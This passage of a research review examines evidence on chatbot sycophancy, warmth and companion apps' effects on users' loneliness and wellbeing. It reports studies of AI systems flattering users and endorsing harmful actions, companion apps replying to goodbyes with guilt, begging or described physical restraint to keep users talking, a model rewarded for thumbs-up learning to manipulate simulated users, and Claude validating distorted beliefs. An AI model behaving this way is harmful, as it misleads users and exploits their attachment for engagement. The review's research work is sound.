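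But the new owner will also decide what the chatbots are for. It is paying little more than a dollar in cash per account for the models and the records of what kept each person talking. It has said it is committed to the existing safety and privacy standards. There is no public specification of what the characters should try to do, so if the owner chooses a new objective, users will have little to compare it with.

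### Asking the public

Two providers, including Anthropic, have let outsiders influence their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a project they called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how the chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small model on them.

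About half of the public's principles overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to promote than behaviour to avoid. The model trained on them was less biased across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and about as good at language and mathematics. The project had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one new principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

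OpenAI calls its effort to gather public input on how its models should behave "collective alignment". In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to contested questions, then checked their choices against its Model Spec. The choices mostly agreed with the Spec. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. It has since written that public feedback, including forms and published criticism, led to many changes to the Spec, but hasn't said how many.

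A thousand people is enough to find out what a population thinks about a clear question. The greater weakness is that both companies chose the questions and kept the final decision. They asked people how a model should respond, but not what the company's growth goals should be or how much weight training should give to users' approval. Those choices may affect a reply about someone's job more than any sentence in a specification does.

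### Whether the interests of providers and users coincide

OpenAI wrote in August 2025, "Our goals are aligned with yours." The company argued that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term.

This is probably true of work that users can check. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and OpenAI's missed sales targets suggest that customers leave when a rival does the job better. Chai's experiment offers some support for companions too, because a reward for avoiding answers that users would discard brought more people back than a reward for keeping them talking.

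But the argument shows only that help leads to return visits. A company that tracks return visits has to infer help from them, and people also come back out of habit, loneliness or a liking for praise. The woman with the job may have no reason to open the app again that week if she gets good advice, but she may be back the next evening if she gets flattery. By the time she can't pay her rent, she may not connect that with the chatbot.

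The flattering version of GPT-4o is the clearest evidence that what brings users back does not always help them. Users returned to it more often, but OpenAI still withdrew it. The company later promised to block launches over bad behaviour, whatever the A/B tests showed, which would be unnecessary if the versions that brought users back were always the ones that helped them.

Providers sometimes act against their own metrics. OpenAI did so when it replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, though the memo with the 5% goal went out two months later.

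## What experiments show about effects on users

OpenAI's experience with the flattering version of GPT-4o did not show how the flattery affected the average user. Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show this either, because people who confide in a chatbot every night already differ from people who don't. A randomised experiment assigns people to chatbots by chance, so if large groups later differ, the chatbot is probably the cause.

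The results depend a lot on what the comparison group does instead. The same chatbot may compare well with an evening of watching videos but poorly with a conversation with a friend.

### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers thousands of requests for personal advice, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did this 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of cases when given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

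The figures for advice and for harmful actions leave out the many replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. When the models did take a side, they heavily favoured the user.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined a conflict in which most people would blame them, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. All participants then rated themselves on seven-point scales.

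After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts: 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Changing the tone of the reply, or telling participants that a human had written it, made no clear difference to these judgments.

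People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it with a similar question. A provider that looked only at ratings and return visits would therefore choose that chatbot, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

The main weakness is that one chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so the gap between them combines the effects of approval and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built one by having a second model remove validating language from each reply. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person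 more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

Both results may be right, because blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologise. Together they suggest that much of the harm in a single conversation comes from the criticism that a sycophantic chatbot leaves out. Leaving it out can still matter a good deal. If the chatbot says nothing about her savings, the woman with the job faces much the same risk of falling behind on rent whether it praised her courage or stayed neutral.

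### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few trials of sycophancy that lasted longer than a day. Between January and April 2026, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it could cause some harm.

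The sycophantic chatbot had little effect on most measures. The sycophantic and neutral groups spent the same amount of time with other people, felt about equally well understood by them, and showed the same intellectual humility. Participants' mood did not differ between the chatbots either.

Two differences did appear. People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20), which means a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

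The effect is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. The proposed explanation is plausible, though. Participants felt nearly as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may make friends seem like harder work by comparison. This narrow gap in feeling understood statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction.

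In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for providers that hope to solve sycophancy by letting users set the chatbot's personality.

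### What people like and what helps them

Warmth is harder to judge than agreement, since a chatbot can be friendly and still tell the truth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how much warmth people like and whether it benefits them, in a trial of 2,028 British adults. The AI Security Institute's figures on emotional use come from the same trial's opening survey.

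The researchers needed chatbots that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user but in little else. Written instructions are a blunt tool for this, and users can talk a model out of them. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers inside Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, while it was writing. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, they replaced it with

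h′ = h + λv

Here v is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the team trained to make relationship-seeking replies more likely, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, expressed emotions, described experiences it could not have had, and took a keen interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it was unchanged. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose while the text stayed coherent.

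Each participant then talked to one of five versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experiment also randomised whether they discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. The table compares participants given relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with those given relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
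|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
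| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

People liked the warm versions more and became more attached to them, but were neither better nor worse off. The margin of error for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction over a month.

Participants' preference for the relationship-seeking versions also faded. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as they came to find the warm chatbots slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A provider that collects preferences after one conversation, as most do, will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm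 personality a month later.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at the highest level. By the team's automated scoring, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. If that trend continues, providers that follow users' preferences would probably end up near the level that creates the most attachment.

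Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would develop it. If the conversations were also emotional, the estimate falls to one in every 11. But "wanting" here means sadness when a conversation ends, which is far milder than clinical dependence, and noisy ratings would put some people in this group by chance.

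The topic of conversation also had a small effect. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They did about as well as a separate group that had used the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm. But people were not randomly assigned to that separate group, so the trial is much better at comparing kinds of chatbot and conversation than at comparing using a chatbot with not using one.

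### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, made up of three ways of talking and three kinds of conversation:

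- text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive;
- personal topics, such as what the participant was grateful for, impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, or anything the participant liked.

They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

The March 2025 version of the paper reports several differences between the conditions. For instance, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The effects were tiny, with regression coefficients no larger than 0.11. The abstract of what appears to be a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant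 effects of the assigned conditions.

The later wording is probably safer, because the first analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the conditions themselves changed how long people stayed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. At six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing unusually keen text users with average users of the engaging voice, which undid some of the balance that random assignment had created.

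The finding most people remember from this trial is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw other people less. But they chose to spend that extra time rather than being assigned to, and loneliness may have been the reason. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because loneliness can also change during the trial. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he will probably talk to the chatbot more and also report more loneliness in the fourth week, even if the chatbot has done him no harm or has helped a little.

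Average loneliness across the trial fell slightly over the four weeks. This is not good evidence of a benefit, because every group used a chatbot and the season may have caused the drop. The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour.

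### Replies to users who say goodbye

A chatbot that tries to stop people from leaving would be a more direct sign of an engagement objective. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for this in six popular companion apps. They ran 200 short conversations on each app, said goodbye, and classified the app's reply. They describe these as "real farewells" in the abstract, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list.

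On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer, and others described the character physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

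The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with one of six messages taken from the apps or modelled on them, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied like this.

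| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begging the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

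Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. The hint that there was more to say had the largest effect (d = 1.02), about five times the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophancy. It worked by making people curious, while the pushier replies mostly provoked people into answering back. Enjoyment explained none of the extra time. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the begging companion that it had been "more than enough".

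De Freitas and colleagues found the same effect of the hint in 1,160 people from a nationally representative panel. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on long acquaintance.

Begging and physical restraint put people off the app, which gives providers a reason to avoid them. The hint was the most effective way to keep people in the conversation, and it did not put them off or do the provider any detectable harm. An A/B test that measured conversation length would therefore favour it, and few users would complain. Users may have some natural protection, since a later summary by the HBS AI Institute says curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they sense an intention to manipulate.

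These experiments measured effects over the next few minutes and did not track whether anyone came back the next day. The participants had never used the companion, were paid for their time, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Chai's experiment suggests that annoying replies reduce retention, so a provider that measured return visits might reject tactics that a provider measuring minutes would keep. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. Only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish contained a goodbye, although longer conversations were more likely to have one.

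### Loneliness, with and without a chatbot

Julian De Freitas also led the best-known experiments that found benefits from companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and reported how lonely they felt. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a friendly and empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had only a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none, so the relief did not come merely from having something to do. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that a companion also reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and that feeling heard explained the relief.

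The researchers found similar relief when people had a conversation every day for a week. This is good evidence that a companion can ease loneliness for an evening. That relief is worth having for someone who has nobody to call late at night, even if it does not last.

Trials that look for a lasting reduction in loneliness have been less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia followed 296 students in their first semester, when many students know few people. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted daily with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that chatting with the AI helped no more than writing in the journal.

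The comparison was not perfectly even. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out. A fellow student can also become a friend to have lunch with. That is an advantage of people over chatbots, but it means the trial compares more than texting styles.

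In the largest trial so far, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and compared them with a group that carried on as before. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, half of them in the conversation group. That group found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

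This is probably the most important result of 2026 on companionship. The study had the comparison group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked, and its participants used real products instead of a chatbot built for an experiment. The fall in time spent with others suggests how the harm might arise. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

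The harm may be small, since a trial this large can detect average differences well under a tenth of a standard deviation, and Osmonbekov's report gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and being told to confide in a machine every day may make some people notice how lonely they are. People who would never choose to confide in a machine may react differently from those who seek it out. The result is a good reason not to recommend daily AI conversations to everyone as a cure for loneliness, but it does not prove that someone who already has an AI companion would be happier without it.

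Some chatbots may affect users better because of what they are designed for. The same 2026 review describes a six-week study in which university students assigned to a wellness-oriented companion ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students without it. One such study cannot outweigh the French trial, but the two results are compatible, because an app designed to improve well-being may have different effects from a general assistant that people choose for themselves and use as they like.

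The results of the short and long trials are also compatible. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their health. An hour of relief every evening can fail to produce any lasting benefit, particularly if it replaces a phone call that would have led to an invitation.

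### Which links the experiments have tested

To show that an optimisation objective harms users, researchers must show that it changes the chatbot's behaviour and that the change makes users worse off. Different experiments have tested different parts of this.

| Link | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| From objective to behaviour | Rewarding hearts made Meta's assistant say goodbye more often; rewarding thumbs-up taught a model to manipulate simulated users | Whether companion providers' objectives cause manipulative replies to goodbyes |
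| From behaviour to use | Such replies hold people for about a minute; sycophancy raises the stated wish to return | Whether either keeps people using a chatbot for months |
| From behaviour to attitudes | Sycophancy makes people surer that they are right; warmth increases attachment | What later happens to the friendship, the marriage or the job |
| From behaviour to well-being | A month of warmth makes little average difference to adults | Effects over years, on children, or on people in a crisis |

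The audit of goodbyes in the first row cannot show whether companion apps try to keep users from leaving because their providers want longer conversations. Chai Research openly optimises for retention, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five that produced any. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, but without access to their training data and rewards, outsiders cannot tell whether the replies came from an engagement reward, written instructions, or romantic fiction that the models had learned to imitate. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which fits the idea that design aims matter, but it differs from the other apps in many ways.

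The last row matters most for severe harm. Like A/B tests, trials of a few thousand people are too small to detect harms as rare as the suicides and breakdowns in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. It would also be unethical to assign someone in a crisis to a chatbot that encourages them.

The models tested are also getting old. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which became unavailable in ChatGPT during their study. Newer models may be less sycophantic, better at recognising distress, or better at holding users' attention. The experiments on behaviour still apply to any chatbot that behaves the same way, but they don't show how many current ones do.

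None of these experiments tests the whole causal chain from training objective to user harm. That would require training two versions of a chatbot on different objectives, randomly assigning users to them, and asking those users months later how they were doing. Providers already take the first two steps whenever they A/B test newly trained models.

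## What usage data and surveys show across populations

Usage data can reveal problems too rare for a trial to detect, because OpenAI's records cover all of ChatGPT's users. Surveys can follow people for a year, far longer than the trials did. But without random assignment, it's much harder to tell which changes the chatbot caused.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

Alongside their trial, OpenAI and MIT studied how people were already using ChatGPT. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. Each classifier is a language model that checks one thing about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support or the chatbot has used a pet name.

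The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In an early sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. The researchers compared randomly chosen voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth of these users, and in more than half of conversations for a few.

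Average effects can mislead when so few people account for so much of the emotional use. If emotional use lowered well-being by half a standard deviation in one user in twenty and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. The British trial of warm chatbots, with a margin of error of 0.05, would probably have missed a drop that small. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges this problem.

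Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. For about 400 people, the team could compare survey answers with conversations, and those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But only volunteers answered, and the study left out anyone who had reported being under 18.

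Over three months, emotional cues stayed about as common or became rarer for most heavy users, but became more common for a small group. Phang and colleagues drew no causal conclusions from this part of their work, because OpenAI's logs do not show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the loss of a job or a partner, caused the increase.

In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). This is compatible with Pew's finding that 10% of American adults get emotional support or advice from chatbots, because someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month may send it hundreds of messages about other things.

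### What small rates mean at scale

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
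|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially. Because these conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier will wrongly flag many people.

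If the rate were still 0.07%, it would amount to 840,000 of today's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates, and the rate may have changed as the models and users changed. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, people over 35 now send a larger share of messages than they did a year ago in almost every country. If older users are less prone to psychosis, the rate could fall without any improvement in ChatGPT.

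The 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms in any of them, since people also become psychotic without a chatbot. If ChatGPT raises the risk by a tenth, it caused about 51,000 of these cases. If it lowers the risk by a tenth, there would have been about 62,000 more cases without it. OpenAI would have reported 0.07% either way, and also if ChatGPT had no effect. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, which OpenAI's logs don't include. The headline of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* therefore goes beyond the data.

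A weekly figure also doesn't establish how many people show these signs over a year. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to 29 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could probably narrow this range, since it can link conversations to accounts.

The estimate is most useful as a measure of how many people depend on a good reply. If ChatGPT answered badly in only 5% of these cases, 28,000 people a week would get a bad reply at a dangerous moment, regardless of what caused their illness.

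### Conversations in which Claude takes over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis published by Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really her own, or acting against her values.

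Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. If the woman with the job lets Claude decide for her and sends its resignation letter word for word, that counts as potential disempowerment. Whether Claude has actually disempowered her depends on whether she wanted to leave.

Another Claude model rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer.

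The overall rate understates the risk of personal use because about 40% of conversations were about software, and less than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%.

In these conversations, Claude most often validated what the user already believed, in some cases with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a larger claim. It seldom invented falsehoods. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

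In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its value judgments in ways that went against their own values, and in many of these cases they had already expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations low ratings mainly when they have noticed the harm.

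This comparison has its own selection problem because it compares different people, and those who want validation may be more generous raters. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid Claude. However, people in the randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly, so the ratings of Claude probably partly reflect a real preference.

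Anthropic's training does not necessarily reinforce users' preference for disempowering answers. When the team used a standard reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers barely changed. Selection did not increase that share as much as users' ratings would suggest, but it did not substantially reduce it either.

Among conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more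 of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

The classification prompts are public, so other providers could run the same analysis. The large companion apps, where such conversations are presumably more common, don't appear to have published comparable figures.

### Lonely people and companions

Selection is an even greater problem in research on companions, because loneliness is both the harm that researchers are looking for and a reason to start using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions an earlier study in which 90% of student users were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. Such a comparison mixes two quantities:

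difference between users and others = effect of the chatbot on its users + difference that would exist anyway

The survey results are consistent with the chatbot either reducing or increasing loneliness, depending on how many of these users would have been lonely without it. If 95% would have been, the chatbot reduced the share who are lonely by 5 percentage points, even though its users are still far lonelier than other students. If only 60% would have been, it increased that share by 30 points.

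In a 2025 survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, people who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but this gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or told it a lot about themselves. People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship there. The researchers asked about the size of people's social networks, which helps account for this, but a single survey cannot show whether the unhappiness or the companion came first. The headline of PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) mentions only the possibility that the companions cause the unhappiness.

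Largely the same team then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). To account for selection, they adjusted for each person's well-being at the start. After this adjustment, earlier use had no significant direct association with later well-being.

The study did find a small indirect association, calculated by multiplying two others. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and those who used them more a year later had lower well-being. The indirect association was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity of use, and −0.02 for both companionship and self-disclosure. A drop of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

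Even this may not be an effect of the chatbot. The second association compares use and well-being measured at the same time, so people who became unhappy during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of their lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it is unclear whether chatbot use reduced that contact or people who already had less of it turned to chatbots.

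The study lost 63% of its participants, which adds to the uncertainty. Most had left the recruitment platform and could not be contacted. Intensive users were less likely to return, and people with low well-being were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences but acknowledge that this cannot remove bias from unmeasured factors.

Among the 331 people who still used chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A survey of why people start using Character.AI would not predict how they end up using it.

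For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

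The study was exploratory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The two measures may capture different things, since someone can feel more alone in the evenings while keeping the same friends. Still, the result is good evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

### Changes in what Replika users write

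Another way to handle selection is to compare how companion users and similar non-users changed. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each person first appeared in a Replika forum.

There were three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals and never about AI. From each person's earlier posts, the researchers estimated a propensity score, the probability that someone who wrote like this would turn out to be a Replika user. They compared only people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users. They then calculated a difference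 in differences:

effect = (after − before, for Replika users) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

This removes any constant difference between the groups. If Replika users were always lonelier by the same amount, for example, that difference would not affect the estimates. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of posts with signs of each problem.

| Signs of | Compared with users of general chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with other Reddit users |
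|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine increases are statistically significant. The paper also reports relative differences between the matched groups, which look far more alarming, at 63–106% for loneliness. Posts about loneliness are rare, so a large relative difference can be a small absolute one. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which was a change for the better.

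The method cannot remove the influence of events, such as a break-up, that happen around the time someone starts using Replika. Many of the 18 AI companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had started during a lonely period or when they had nobody else to turn to. A first post in a Replika forum is also a poor guide to when someone started using the app.

Some of the increase in suicidal thoughts may come from losing a companion rather than from having one. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and that users' grief led moderators of its main forum to pin suicide hotlines. Yuan and colleagues selected Replika users from posts written in that forum from January 2023 onwards. Harm from losing a companion would still be a harm, but it would be as much an argument for continuity of service as an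 argument against companions.

### Effects beyond the individual user

Surveys can miss the effects of chatbots on people who don't use them. Suppose a woman used to spend an hour a week talking things over with a friend, and now asks a chatbot instead. Both lose that hour of company, even though the friend has never used a chatbot. A survey comparing users with non-users would find no difference between them, although both are worse off.

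Zhang and colleagues argue in *Living with AI Companions* that many such losses could together weaken the networks and trust that communities depend on. This is plausible, but they collected data only on users.

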